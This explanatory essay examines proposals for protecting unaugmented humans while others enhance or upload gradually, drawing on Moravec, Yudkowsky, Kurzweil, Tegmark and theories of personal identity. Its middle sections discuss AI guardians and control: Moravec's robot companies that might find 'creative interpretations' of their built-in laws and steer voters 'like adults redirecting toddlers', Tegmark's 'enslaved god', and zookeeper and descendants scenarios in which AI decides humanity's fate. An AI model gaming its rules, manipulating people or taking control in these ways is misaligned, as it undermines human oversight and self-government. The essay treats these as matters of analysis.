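# Keeping unaugmented humans while others change gradually: the proposals, personal identity and the objections

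## What is being proposed, and what does it assume?

Several writers on advanced AI have described a future in which people who want to stay as they are keep a protected place, while others choose to alter their bodies and minds step by step until they are no longer recognisably human. For example, a woman might keep the body and mind she was born with, while her brother accepts one small mental upgrade every year for a thousand years. In the first year he remembers names a little better, but by the last he thinks in ways his sister could not follow even if he tried to explain them.

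This divided future assumes two things. The first, a political claim, is that those who decline the changes can remain safe and free. The second, a claim about personal identity, is that those who change gradually are still themselves at the end, so that the brother has lived one very long life and was not replaced by somebody else at some unnoticed point. *How humans will achieve immortality by transcending biology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the second claim plainly. The post grants that a brain implant could take over its owner and merely mimic him, but argues that improving the implant in small increments would give the person time to adjust, so that it always remained part of him.

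The claim about persons has to hold for one individual, while the political claim has to hold for a population and the institutions around it, over a period longer than almost any state has lasted. If the sister also refuses medicine that would lengthen her life, she sees perhaps eighty of her brother's upgrades before she dies. At twenty-five years to a generation, about forty generations of her descendants follow her before he reaches his last upgrade.

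The sister is an unaugmented human, a person who declines technological change to mind or body beyond some stated limit. A reserve is the territory or legal status that protects people like her, and the guardian is the AI system or institution that enforces the reserve's terms. Her brother is undergoing gradual self-transformation. If he changes too much to count clearly as human, he becomes a posthuman.

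How much he changes depends heavily on what "small" means. If each yearly upgrade raises some capacity, such as the number of things he can hold in mind at once, by one per cent, that capacity will have grown about 21,000-fold after a thousand upgrades. At a tenth of one per cent a year, it will have grown 2.7-fold, which would make him remarkable but perhaps still recognisable. The first result is radical enhancement, which raises abilities far beyond anything humans have had. The second is closer to moderate enhancement, which stays within or near the human range.

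### The range of changes

Drugs and genetic changes are the least radical of the proposed enhancements, because they alter the chemistry or growth of a brain that stays biological. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) includes among its standard examples drugs that improve memory, mood or thinking, and genetic interventions meant to lengthen life.

Implants come next, because they add a device to the brain. Vance's *The Merge* describes how Noland Arbaugh, the first recipient of an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink, can move a cursor with his mind. The company counted 21 trial participants worldwide in January 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, and no health authority has approved the device. By Neuralink's figures, an able-bodied person with a mouse transmits 8 to 10 bits a second on average. Several participants have reached that range,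 and one has passed it. The implants thus let some paralysed people control a cursor roughly as well as an able-bodied person with a mouse, which is a far smaller change than those the brother undergoes in later centuries.

A deeper change is gradual replacement, in which surgeons or machines exchange parts of a working brain, a few at a time, for artificial parts that do the same job. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1994) described a progression in which people would first replace worn body parts, then augment their brains, and eventually replace their brains entirely. Uploading instead copies the functional organisation of a person's brain and runs their mind on a computer. The original brain may or may not survive the copying.

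The most far-reaching proposal is growth without any fixed limit. In *The Age of Robots*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1993) imagined minds that leave Earth and compound their own intelligence in space for a very long time "before making the barest mark on the galaxy". Such a mind would be a superintelligence, an intellect far above the best human minds in nearly every field.

This ordering is based on how much of the original brain remains, which can differ from how much of the original mind remains. If perfect substitutes replaced a patient's neurons one by one, the patient might notice nothing and keep every memory and habit. A strong enough drug could change someone's character within a month while leaving every neuron in place. The brother's upgrades could replace his neurons, change his character, or do both.

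### Where "unaugmented" stops

The sister says she wants to stay as she is, but she may also want glasses, vaccines and, at seventy, a pacemaker. Moravec counted pacemakers and hearing aids among the "faint hints" of the technology that would enhance humans, so on his account her pacemaker would be an early step in the same process her brother is going through.

Philosophers and doctors have tried for decades to separate treatment from enhancement, mainly to settle what medicine owes patients. On the usual definition, an enhancement is a biomedical intervention that improves form or function beyond what health requires. It follows, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that no technology is an enhancement in itself. Surgery that strengthens an ankle is treatment for an injured cyclist and enhancement for a healthy one who wants a competitive advantage. A reserve therefore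 could not keep enhancement out just by publishing a list of forbidden devices, because someone would have to ask what each device was for.

One way to distinguish treatment from enhancement is by normal function. Treatment restores a person to what humans of the same age and sex can typically do, and anything more is enhancement. Vaccines are a problem for this view because they can raise resistance to disease above the normal level. Powered wheelchairs are also a problem because they do not tire. On a strict reading, they would count as treatment only if they stopped at the distance where a walker would give out. Using the best humans as the benchmark instead of typical ones avoids some of these results, but then only capacities that no human has ever had would count as enhancement.

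Another approach counts an intervention as treatment only if it addresses a diagnosable disease. Growth hormone is then treatment for a child with a deficiency and enhancement for a child without one, and the sister's pacemaker clearly counts as treatment. But this approach leaves the decision to whoever keeps the list of diseases, and the health professions have a long record of bringing new problems under medical control. That hardly matters over a few years, but in a reserve meant to last for centuries, the line would move with medical opinion. If doctors came to class ageing as a disease, treating it would be allowed, and an "unaugmented" woman might live long enough to see all thousand of her brother's upgrades.

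An insurer uses the line to decide who pays for an operation, so it matters a good deal that the line tracks genuine need. A reserve's guardian would use it to decide who may stay. A somewhat arbitrary line could work for that, as an arbitrary voting age does, provided people can tell which side they are on.

Every proposal draws such a line somewhere. Moravec would let people on Earth perfect their health, strength, intelligence and longevity within "broad human bounds", and would require anyone who wanted more to leave the planet. The strictest proposals are for communities that give up modern technology in the manner of the Amish. The looser forecasts also contain a line, even if nobody enforces it. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, expects many people to go on living much as before while some decide to "plug in". His line is whether a person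 connects.

If the brother's capacity grows by one per cent a year, it doubles about every seventy years, so he would spend decades within a limit like Moravec's. Then one year's upgrade, no larger in proportion than the one before, would put him over the limit, and he would lose his home. Any sharp limit on a gradual process has this effect. This does not prove that the limit is bad, but it does mean that the legal limit will probably not coincide with any deep change in who he is.

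### The same person

Whether the brother is still himself depends first on what "same" means. In *The unimportance of identity*, Derek Parfit used two white billiard balls to distinguish two senses of the word. The balls are qualitatively identical, meaning exactly similar, but not numerically identical, because they are two balls. If someone paints one red, it is no longer qualitatively identical to how it was before, but it is still numerically the same ball.

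Similarity comes in degrees. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on identity, a poodle and a Great Dane are similar in that both are dogs, and two poodles are more similar still. Numerical identity, as most philosophers understand it, is all or nothing, but something can change greatly and remain numerically the same thing. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) gives the example of a fifty-year-old woman whom we might unequivocally judge to be the same person as a certain ten-year-old, although she now fills quite different social roles.

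Everyone can agree that after a thousand years of upgrades, the brother at the end is qualitatively very different from the brother at the start. The dispute is over whether they are numerically identical, meaning that they are one being rather than two. Everyday speech blurs this distinction. People say of a friend who has lost much of her memory, or whose character has changed, that she is "a different person now". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, people who say this assume that she still exists and has become a different sort of person. Whether she still exists is a separate question, about numerical identity. On some theories, the answer depends on psychological links between the earlier and the later person. On others, it depends on the survival of a body or a living organism.

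Philosophers also ask what matters in survival, meaning whether the earlier person should care about the later one as she does about herself. The encyclopedia illustrates the question with an example. Surgeons are about to move one person's brain into another person's head, and whoever wakes up will be in terrible pain unless one of the two pays a large sum beforehand. If both are entirely selfish, which of them has a reason to pay? The natural answer is the one who will wake up. Parfit denied that identity supplies the reason. On views like his, a selfish person could have reason to pay for the comfort of someone who was not strictly himself, provided that the right psychological relation held between them. Other philosophers, including Ernest Sosa and Trenton Merricks, have defended the importance of identity.

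The two questions can have different answers for the brother. He might remain the same being for all thousand years, yet by the end care about nothing he once cared about, so that as a young man he could feel little more than curiosity about his future self. Or he might, by some strict standard, have ceased to exist in the sixth century but left a successor for whose sake it made sense to save money and avoid risks. "Still themselves" in the second claim could mean identity, grounds for self-interested concern, or both, and an argument for one does not necessarily support the other.

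The pace of change also doesn't settle by itself whether the brother remains the same person. Altman writes that "the merge happens slowly" and that living through it will probably feel manageable, but that is a prediction about experience. Each upgrade could feel manageable to the brother even if the man who remembers the last one is not the man who agreed to the first.

### Why AI enters

The proposals rely on AI for the technology, the wealth and the enforcement. But the questions about persons would be the same if human surgeons made all the parts without AI, over many centuries.

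The most direct of these assumptions concerns the technology. Altman argues that AI could compress a decade's research into a year or even a month, and he mentions that high-bandwidth connections between brains and computers might arrive by about 2035. AI companies have also begun to invest in the field. In January 2026 OpenAI joined the first funding round of Merge Labs, a laboratory whose stated mission is "bridging biological and artificial intelligence" (OpenAI, *Investing in Merge Labs*, 2026). An investment shows that a company wants the technology, but it is weak evidence that anything beyond present implants will work.

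The wealth matters most to people who decline augmentation, because they would need an income but have little to sell in an economy where machines do every job better. Moravec wanted voters to tax the robot companies and pay out the proceeds as a pension to the entire "original-model human race". *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve possible futures that the physicist Max Tegmark sketched in his book *Life 3.0*. In one, humans live peacefully beside uploads and cyborgs (people who are part machine) under a guaranteed income. In another, superintelligences share the world as well, and property rights keep the peace.

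Enforcement is the hardest of the three to supply without AI. Moravec worried that transformed humans "of arbitrary power and little accountability" might trample the planet, by accident if not on purpose, and a police force of ordinary people could do little to stop them. He proposed building the law into the character of the robot companies, including clauses that would make them act together against any outlaw. Whatever the details, the weaker group's protection would rest on machines stronger than any of its members. The brother needs only his upgrades to work, but the political claim assumes that those machines will behave well for as long as the reserve lasts.

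### How the claims come apart

Either claim can be false while the other is true. In one of Tegmark's scenarios, an all-powerful AI keeps some humans around, and they feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. The political claim fails here because it requires people to be both safe and free, and these humans are not free, though they may be perfectly safe. The other claim could still be true, since the brother may be thriving elsewhere as the same person he always was.

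In the opposite case, the reserve works. The sister's descendants govern themselves and the guardian keeps its word, but the people who left have all ceased to exist without anyone noticing. The philosopher Susan Schneider raises this possibility in an excerpt from her book *Artificial You* (2019), which Nautilus published. After too many changes, she writes, the person who remains "may not even be you", and people who enhance themselves may end their lives without knowing it. She also warns that microchips might fail to support consciousness. If so, a patient who replaced the wrong parts of the brain would leave behind something that behaved like a person but felt nothing. In neither case would the neighbours notice anything wrong, because the being that left the clinic would answer to the brother's name and say, sincerely or seemingly so, that all was well.

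The claims are independent, but if one is false, the stakes of the other change. If staying is unsafe, people will accept upgrades they do not want, and the brother's path would not be freely chosen. If gradual change destroys the person, the reserve is the only place where anyone survives, and a guardian that lets people leave has to decide what to tell them first.

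## What arrangements have been proposed for people who stay as they are?

Before the sister could move into a reserve, its founders would have to decide how much change disqualifies a person, what land the reserve occupies, who guards it and what its residents live on. They would also need rules for leaving and returning, and for children, who never agreed to the arrangement. Moravec discussed these details more fully than most, first in his 1993 essay and then in his 1999 book, *Robot*.

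### A pension from birth

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec predicted that robots would take over nearly all productive work during the twenty-first century. People could still try to earn a living by entertaining or serving one another, but he thought this economy would run out of money. A musician today depends on listeners who earn wages on farms and in factories and offices. Once robots run the farms and factories, households would still pay those companies for food and goods, but hardly any of the money would come back, because robots don't pay for entertainment. In what he called the "ridiculous extreme", warehouses would fill with essential goods that nobody could afford.

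Moravec's remedy was the pension funded by taxes on those companies. In the United States, the government could pay it through Social Security by gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* quotes him as favouring redistribution "despite my free-market reflexes". He saw no point in rewarding people for working harder when even their best work could not match a machine's. As an alternative, he mentioned an early-1980s proposal by James Albus, who headed the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards, to give every citizen stock in trusts that owned the automated industries.

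Under Albus's scheme, the sister would own stock, which she could sell or gamble away. Moravec's pension would be harder for her to squander, but voters could ruin her by cutting it. Moravec expected that protecting these benefits would become voters' main job.

Competition for the robot companies would also limit the pension. Moravec thought large cities and countries would lose importance and people would regroup into "tribes", each living on taxes from these companies. A tribe that taxed too heavily would drive the companies away and lose its income. In the interview with Blair, he suggested that international bodies similar to the World Bank could protect countries too weak to secure such terms alone.

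The tribes could live very differently from one another. Some might imitate an earlier period, as the Amish do today, while others might change themselves as much as the law allowed. The sister's community might refuse all new medicine, while a neighbouring one might have members who were centuries old, provided the law still counted such a lifespan as human.

### Guardians with the law built in

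The companies that paid for the sister's pension would also be her guardians. Moravec gave robots no vote and called the vote one of the very few advantages humans would keep. He saw little wrong with this arrangement, because engineers could build a robot that enjoyed serving.

The method relies on how Moravec expected a company's artificial mind to work. One immensely powerful part would predict the results of possible actions and plan accordingly. A much simpler part would score those results as good or bad. Moravec wanted lawmakers to write the law into the simpler part. If the planner found a clever way to cheat pensioners, the scoring part would rate the result as bad, and the company would drop the plan. He suggested including the entire body of corporate law, with its human rights and competition rules, and using weights to settle conflicts between rules. He admitted that companies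 might find "creative interpretations", so lawmakers would need a period of adjustment before the rules worked as intended.

Moravec added safeguards in case a company went wrong anyway. Clauses against outlaws would require the other companies to refuse to deal with the offender and, if necessary, to use force. Competition rules would make companies that grew too large split up, so that none could dominate the rest. The law would also limit the powers that companies could sell to people, because a person with enough machinery could do as much damage as a rogue company.

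These safeguards don't cover a problem that Moravec himself described. Companies competing for customers would build ever more accurate models of human psychology and use small cues to steer people "like adults redirecting toddlers". Those customers are also the voters who write the companies' laws, so a company could obey every existing rule and still influence the next ones. A broad reading of the human-rights provisions might forbid this, but he did not propose a specific law against it.

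### The price of leaving

Moravec considered two simpler policies before he settled on his own. If the law banned radical enhancement, he thought, some people would transform themselves in secret, and their discovery by the authorities could lead to "very ugly confrontations". If the law allowed everything, transformed humans might trample the planet. He therefore chose the limit of "broad human bounds" and required a sacrifice from anyone who went further.

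In *The Age of Robots*, people who exceed the limits have to give up their legal standing as human beings, protection by the corporate police, their pensions, the vote, and residence on Earth. In return, they get a severance payment large enough to set up a comfortable home in space. After that, they get neither help nor interference from Earth. Moravec thought that voters might also let each person who leaves keep one copy of themselves on Earth, with its psychology altered so that it preferred to stay.

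The brother would lose all five on the same day. A gentler law could withdraw them in stages, perhaps taking his vote when his intelligence began to distort elections and his right of residence only when his powers became a physical danger. Moravec's rule is easier to enforce because it withdraws them all at once, so no one beyond the limits may be on Earth. The drawback is that the brother would lose police protection just as he moved to a place without police.

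The sister could still visit her brother, because Moravec expected pensioners to be able to buy trips anywhere in the Solar System. He set no terms for the brother to visit her. He also did not provide for someone who leaves, regrets it, reverses his upgrades and asks to come home. This is a serious omission because the change is so large, and the brother could make it at twenty-five, when he could only guess what he would want at three hundred.

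### How long the settlement would last

Moravec called the inhabitants of space "Exes". Some would be ex-humans like the brother, and others would be former company divisions whose parent firms on Earth had failed. The divisions would start out with the built-in laws, but these laws would rarely apply so far from people and taxes, and would matter less as the divisions redesigned themselves. The ex-humans would be free of mandatory law from the start.

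Moravec expected the Exes to compete. If one fell behind, its neighbours would take over its space, materials, energy and useful thoughts. He thought being "eaten" in this way might be the usual fate of people who stayed on Earth too long before leaving. A few latecomers might escape to other stars, and he compared them to newly hatched turtles crossing a beach under "greedy swooping birds". Others could negotiate in advance with an established Ex about the terms on which it would absorb them.

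The right to leave would therefore lose value every year. The brother would leave early and have time to grow. If the sister's great-granddaughter followed him, she would get the same payment and legal freedom, but she would arrive among beings that had been improving themselves for a century. Someone who was unsure would have reason to leave at once, even though the arrangement is meant to let people take their time.

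The people who never left would not be safe forever either. Moravec suggested extending the companies' police clauses into a defence of the whole planet. He also had some hope that the Exes would behave well, because they would live a very long time and remember billions of others, which would make a reputation for decency worth having. But the benefits he listed were exchanges and joint ventures, and a pensioner on Earth would have little to contribute to those, so an Ex could be honest with its trading partners and still be careless with everyone else.

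Moravec was more pessimistic in *Robot*. Fehlinger (2001), in *Re*, a mailing-list reply that cited the book by page number, quoted his concession that the "genteel earthling lifestyle cannot last forever". Moravec wrote that something that had developed among the Exes would sooner or later come back and do harm. Fehlinger quoted the book because another list member found it extremely unlikely that Exes would lie in wait for newcomers. The passages support Fehlinger on the main point, though they describe absorption through competition more than an ambush.

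An excerpt from the book Moravec was writing in the early 1990s, printed with Blair's interview, describes an even more complete end. The minds near Earth turn matter into computers until they form an expanding bubble of "cyberspace". The bubble absorbs everything it meets, including the starships of early Exes, and recreates it as a simulation, where those inside may carry on without noticing. Moravec considered them more secure than before, though the sister, who chose the reserve to keep the body she was born with, might well disagree.

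Moravec's settlement is best understood as a long transition. He worked out how people could live comfortably after robots took their jobs, but he did not claim that they could do so indefinitely. The settlement would still be worth having, because if it lasted five hundred years, twenty generations would live under it.

### A refuge with a single guardian

The novelist Greg Egan imagined a similar division in *Diaspora*. Most of its humans are uploads called "citizens", who live in "polises", computers perhaps a few metres across that each hold an enormous population. Far fewer biological people remain on Earth. Some, the "exuberants", have modified their genes, while the "statics", who are most like the sister, have not.

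According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Egan, Greg*, a cosmic disaster destroys those who prefer to stay in the flesh on Earth, and the surviving uploads and AIs scatter to explore elsewhere. A novel isn't evidence about the future, but this one illustrates a weakness in any reserve that occupies a single planet. Even with a perfectly loyal guardian, its residents would be exposed to any disaster that struck the whole planet. The brother could reduce that risk by keeping copies of himself in several places, an option the sister would not have.

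In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used the novel as the starting point for his own proposal. He was writing for the Singularity Institute, which hoped to build a reliably benevolent AI. If it succeeded and the AI became superintelligent very quickly, he expected the AI first to develop extremely advanced manufacturing and then to become a "Sysop", short for system operator. The Sysop would run beneath everything in the Solar System as an operating system runs beneath a computer's programs.

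The Sysop would then offer every living person three choices: upload and receive a six-billionth of the Solar System (the world's population was about six billion at the time), remain on Earth, or stay for a while to think about it. Money would not matter, because a superintelligent AI with such technology would have no use for it.

Yudkowsky borrowed the word "pedestrian" from an acquaintance to describe someone who stays within human limits and twentieth-century technology when other choices are available. He liked the word because pedestrians are slow and get rained on but still have rights, and drivers can't simply run them over. Earth might become their refuge if enough people wanted one.

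This line is stricter than Moravec's. The sister's pacemaker would be acceptable, since doctors were implanting pacemakers well before 2000. A treatment that let her live to two hundred would not be, although Moravec might allow it. But Yudkowsky was describing a kind of person and did not propose an entry test. He did not say what would happen to a pedestrian who accepted one twenty-first-century drug.

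The Sysop would watch over the refuge, where residents would live with twentieth-century tools. Yudkowsky hoped that nobody would notice the Sysop. People could do what they liked with the matter they controlled unless they tried to harm someone. If a man tried to turn his property into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, the attempt would fail, much as a computer refuses an illegal operation. On Earth, the Sysop would stop anyone from assimilating the other residents or creating an AI on a home computer to torment it.

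The brother would fare better under Yudkowsky's proposal than under Moravec's. The same guardian protects leavers and stayers, so he would still be safe after uploading and would have no predators to outrun. The two also differ on what people are owed. Moravec pays the leaver once and then cuts him off, while Yudkowsky treats the Solar System as common property and gives the leaver an equal share.

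### Why one guardian and not many

Yudkowsky thought Egan had not explained why everyone in *Diaspora* had become peaceful. Being free, rich and immortal might satisfy almost everybody, but one aggressor could still start a war. He therefore asked what would happen if many AIs each founded a society with its own rules, and found two problems.

The first is that sooner or later one of the AIs would be an aggressor. He compared it to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If each new AI had a one per cent chance of attacking everyone it could reach, the chance that none of the first hundred would attack is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. For the first five hundred, it is below one per cent. The aggressor would destroy everyone who wasn't already behind the defences of another superintelligence. Pedestrians with twentieth-century technology would be among the first victims.

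This calculation assumes that the risk from each new AI stays about the same. If designers learned from experience and halved the risk each time, starting from one per cent, the total risk would not exceed two per cent however many AIs followed. Yudkowsky gave no reason to rule this out. The established AIs might also inspect each new AI before letting it grow. But if they did this everywhere and always, they would be doing the job he wanted to give to the Sysop.

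The second problem arises when defences are strong. If every society can make itself impregnable, the good ones are safe, but nobody outside can stop a society whose rulers create trillions of conscious beings and torture them. Yudkowsky considered this even worse than the danger of war. It would trouble even people who were in no danger themselves, such as the sister, who could be secure on Earth while such a place existed a few million kilometres away.

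The two problems make a stronger argument together than separately. Yudkowsky did not know whether attack or defence would have the advantage once technology reached its limits. If attack did, independent societies could not protect themselves against the one aggressor, and if defence did, they could not rescue the victims of the closed society. A single guardian present everywhere from the start would avoid both problems, because it could stop the aggressor from arming and the torturer from building defences.

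The arrangement then depends entirely on that guardian. Yudkowsky listed this objection himself, as the claims that no one entity can be trusted with power and that it is unsafe to "put all your eggs in one basket". He answered that these are factual claims, and that if they are true, a benevolent AI would discover this and set up several independent civilisations instead. The programmers would build an AI that cared about the right things and leave it to decide whether a Sysop was a good idea.

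Yudkowsky was just as tentative about the refuge. He called it an anthropomorphic scenario, meaning that it reflected human habits of thought more than knowledge of what a superintelligence would do, and said all his speculations might be as wrong as the best guesses of people a thousand or a million years ago. This makes his proposal harder to assess than Moravec's, which set out terms that a legislature could vote on. Yudkowsky was predicting what a much wiser being might decide, so anyone who disliked a clause could reply that the wiser being would dislike it too.

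### How many people would have to stay

Earth makes up a tiny fraction of the Solar System's mass. Yudkowsky wrote that if at least that fraction of humanity decided to stay, it would seem fair to let these pedestrians keep the planet.

Earth's mass is about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms and the Solar System's is about 2 × 10³⁰, so Earth makes up roughly three millionths of the total. The required number of people is therefore three millionths of six billion, or 18,000, the population of a small town. Each would have about 8,000 square kilometres of land.

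Nearly all of that mass is the Sun, however, and it isn't obvious that anyone could use it. The planets, moons and smaller bodies together weigh about as much as 447 Earths. Counting only these, the pedestrians would need to make up one person in 447, or about 13 million people, to justify keeping the planet. Far more people than that would probably turn down an offer to abandon their bodies, at least in the first few years, so the refuge would pass either version of the test.

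A harder question is whether the division would be fair to the people who stayed. If a billion stayed, they would be a sixth of humanity but have three millionths of the mass. Each would have about 1/55,000 of what each uploader received, or about 1/75 if the Sun is left out. The test can't detect this unfairness because it sets a minimum number of stayers but no maximum.

Perhaps the stayers wouldn't mind. A six-billionth share of the Solar System has about a third of the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid, and most of it would be hot gas. The sister may much prefer a valley with a river. Mass matters to uploads because they can turn it into computers, but people with bodies need air, soil and a tolerable climate, and Earth has nearly all of the Solar System's supply. The stayers would receive almost all of the habitable land. The fairness of the division therefore depends heavily on the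 measure used, and each side could choose the one that made its own share look small.

Children complicate the division further, because an upload could copy itself in an instant. If the Sysop redivided the Solar System whenever someone new appeared, fast copiers would soon leave everyone with very little. Yudkowsky suggested dividing the mass once, among the people alive at the time, and tracking ownership from then on. Anyone who created a new citizen would have to give up part of their own share as a minimum living space, for example enough computing power to run the new mind at full speed for as long as the universe allowed. A parent's remaining share would therefore limit how many children they could have.

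Yudkowsky proposed no equivalent rule for children born in the refuge. A woman born there in the year 2300 would inherit a place on Earth, but she would have missed the division of mass. If she wanted to upload, somebody would have to give her a share, unless her ancestors had kept a claim to theirs. It is unclear whether they could, because Yudkowsky offers the share together with uploading, as the alternative to staying, in one passage but divides the mass among all six billion people in another. Without a reserved share, latecomers would be at a disadvantage, as they would in Moravec's account, though they would be poor rather than preyed upon.

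### Protection by law alone

In 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil imagined unenhanced people with legal protection but no territory. He called them "Mostly Original Substrate Humans" (MOSHs), meaning people who still think mostly with the brain tissue they were born with. In his forecast for 2099, minds that run as software greatly outnumber those that use neurons, and most people who still have neurons also have implants. "Grandfather legislation" requires everyone else to respect the MOSHs. In ordinary law, a grandfather clause exempts existing cases from a new rule.

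MOSHs are safe in this forecast, but the enhanced woman whom Kurzweil interviews in an imaginary dialogue says they are no longer easy to find. Her friends compose music simple enough for a MOSH to follow, mainly because they enjoy the constraint. In the forecast, people without implants can't take a meaningful part in conversations with people who have them. Legal protection of this kind could therefore keep the sister alive and free from interference but leave her with no one to talk to.

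A status without a territory also depends on a definition, and Kurzweil showed how a definition could loosen over time. The "mostly" in MOSH already allows some change. The enhanced woman hears a speech by a leader of a group committed to remaining MOSHs, and she is sure that the speaker has at least one implant. In an earlier chapter set in 2029, officials argue about whom the census should count as a person, and political pressure leads them to require at least some unenhanced brain tissue. By 2099 they count computing power instead of people.

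A reserve with a border would have fewer of these difficulties, since its guardian could check people as they came in. Its residents would also have neighbours. But under Kurzweil's arrangement nobody has to move, and the brother can visit his sister as often as he likes.

### Other ways of living beside superior minds

Conn summarises twelve scenarios that Tegmark describes as possibilities to compare, not as a plan. They are useful because they change one part of the arrangement at a time. For example, two of them have humans living peacefully beside cyborgs and uploads, and differ mainly over property. The libertarian scenario protects it, while the egalitarian one abolishes it and provides a guaranteed income.

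The two arrangements differ in the same way as Albus's stock and Moravec's pension. If property rights keep the peace, the sister is safe as long as she owns enough to live on, but a richer neighbour could tempt her or her grandchildren to sell. If everyone has an income and nobody owns anything, she can't lose her place in the reserve by selling it, but she depends completely on whoever pays her.

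Other scenarios have different guardians. A "benevolent dictator" is an AI that openly runs society under strict rules, and most people there approve. A "protector god" interferes so discreetly that many people doubt it exists, and it tries to preserve their feeling that they control their own lives. Yudkowsky's Sysop falls between these two, since people would know about it but seldom encounter it. A "gatekeeper" interferes only as much as it must to prevent anyone from creating another superintelligence. Cyborgs exist in that world, but technological progress has stopped for good, so the brother could take only the early steps of his journey.

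Shortform's *PDF Summary* of Tegmark's book describes a utopia, created by AI, that contains many different "paradises". There is one for everybody, and people can move to another whenever they want. Of these arrangements, this one gives people the most freedom to move. Someone who regretted leaving a paradise could presumably return, provided that it would accept them and that they had not changed too much to live there.

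Humans might instead try to keep control of the AI. Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, calls this the "enslaved god" and points out that its controllers would need a government that lasted for millennia. A single leader acts efficiently but may be corrupt and will need a successor. If the leadership is too open, outsiders, including the AI, can change its values, but if it is too closed, it cannot learn. By his count, the Catholic Church is the only organisation to have survived for two thousand years, and people criticise it for changing both too much and too little. Moravec's voters would face the same difficulty, since they would have to maintain the companies' laws for as long as they wanted their pensions.

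In Tegmark's "zookeeper" scenario, an AI might maintain a minimal breeding population of humans, as people keep pandas, because it finds them interesting and keeping them takes very few resources. He notes that zoos exist more for the happiness of visitors than of pandas. A promise merely to preserve unaugmented humans would therefore be worth little to the sister, since a guardian could keep it while providing little else.

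In the "descendants" scenario, by contrast, the AIs treat everyone very well but let humanity die out. Each person receives a charming robotic child who learns their values and makes them proud, while a worldwide policy limits people to one human child. If every couple had exactly one, each generation would be half the size of the last, and eight billion people would dwindle to one in about 33 generations, or some 800 years.

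Tegmark doubts that the policy would be necessary, because birth rates might fall far enough on their own once everyone was comfortable and well entertained. If so, nobody would be left in the reserve, even though no guardian had broken a promise and each generation might have considered itself the luckiest ever.

### The terms compared

The table lists the terms of the most complete proposals and two of Tegmark's scenarios in which an AI decides how many humans there will be. "Open" means the author did not settle the matter.

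| Arrangement | Where the line falls | Territory | Guardian | Resources | Leaving and returning | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Improvement within broad human limits | Earth, divided among many communities | Robot companies with built-in laws | Pension from taxes on the companies | Leavers lose five rights and get one payment; return is open | Pension from birth |
| Yudkowsky | Human limits and twentieth-century technology | Earth | One AI for the whole Solar System | Earth for stayers; a six-billionth share for each uploader | People may stay for a time and then decide; return is open | Whoever creates a new citizen provides a minimum living space; births on Earth are open |
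| Kurzweil | Mostly original brain tissue | None | Law | Open | Most people have already changed; return is open | Open |
| Tegmark's zookeeper | Open | Wherever the AI keeps them | An all-powerful AI | Whatever the AI provides | The AI decides | Enough for a minimal breeding population |
| Tegmark's descendants | Open | Open | The AIs that will replace humanity | Excellent care until the end | Open | One human child, plus a robotic child for each person |

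## What makes someone the same person after a change?

Moravec would pay the brother to leave Earth, and Yudkowsky would give him a share of the Solar System. Either offer benefits him only if he is the one who enjoys it, and after enough upgrades he may not be. Philosophers have argued since the seventeenth century about what it takes for a person to persist through change. The first psychological answers were based on memory, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most who have written on the subject since the early twentieth century favour some kind of psychological answer.

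### Memory

In the 1690s, John Locke defined a person as a thinking being that can "consider itself as itself" in different times and places. He wanted to show how God could fairly judge the dead. As Hughes (2013) explains in *Transhumanism and Personal Identity*, Christians expected the dead to be judged in rebuilt bodies, which might contain none of their original matter. If memory makes someone the same person, God can fairly punish whoever remembers committing the sin. Locke also imagined a prince's consciousness entering a cobbler's body. He thought anyone could see that the resulting man, who looks like the cobbler but remembers the prince's life, is the prince.

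Later philosophers turned this idea into a precise rule, the memory criterion. A past or future person is you if and only if you can now remember an experience she had then, or she can then remember an experience you are having now. Locke himself may not have held exactly this view.

Thomas Reid published the classic objection to the memory criterion in 1785, and Schneider (2008), in *Future Minds*, quotes it in full. A schoolmaster flogs a boy for robbing an orchard. The boy becomes an officer, captures an enemy flag and still remembers the flogging. As an old general, he remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. By the memory criterion, the boy is the officer and the officer is the general, but the boy is not the general. That is impossible because identity is transitive, meaning that if A is B and B is C, then A is C.

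The criterion also implies that if you slept without dreaming last night, the person in your bed was someone else, because you remember nothing from that time. Critics complained too that it is circular, because people can remember only their own experiences, so we would need to know who had an experience before we could call anything a memory of it. The usual answer replaces memory with "quasi-memory", an accurate apparent memory that the original experience caused in the right way, whoever had it.

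### Links and chains

Reid's general can be the same person as the boy if an unbroken chain of psychological links joins them. Parfit (1973) called direct links between a person at two times psychological connectedness, and a chain of such links psychological continuity. A direct link holds between an experience and the memory of it, between an intention and the act that carries it out, and between different expressions of a lasting trait. The general remembers none of the boy's experiences, but there is continuity of memory between them if on every day in between he remembered the day before.

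Parfit later added a threshold, because a chain with very weak links would prove little. Connectedness is strong if the number of direct links is at least half the number that hold over every day in the life of nearly every actual person. Continuity then requires overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Suppose an ordinary person has 10,000 links from one day to the next (an invented figure). A patient who loses 3,000 of them overnight is still strongly connected to her earlier self, but if she loses 6,000, fewer than half remain and the chain breaks.

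A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare points out that continuity is transitive and connectedness is not. This makes continuity the better candidate for identity, which is also transitive. But Parfit thought connectedness mattered more for survival, so a person could last a very long time while gradually losing what makes survival worth caring about. David Lewis gave the extreme case of a Methuselah who lives for centuries.

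The best argument for the psychological view is the transplant case. If surgeons moved your cerebrum, the upper part of the brain, into another head, the person who woke up would have your memories and plans and would be sure that she was you. Most people are inclined to agree with her. On this view, you also remain the same person through sleep, because your beliefs last through the night and cause the ones you have in the morning.

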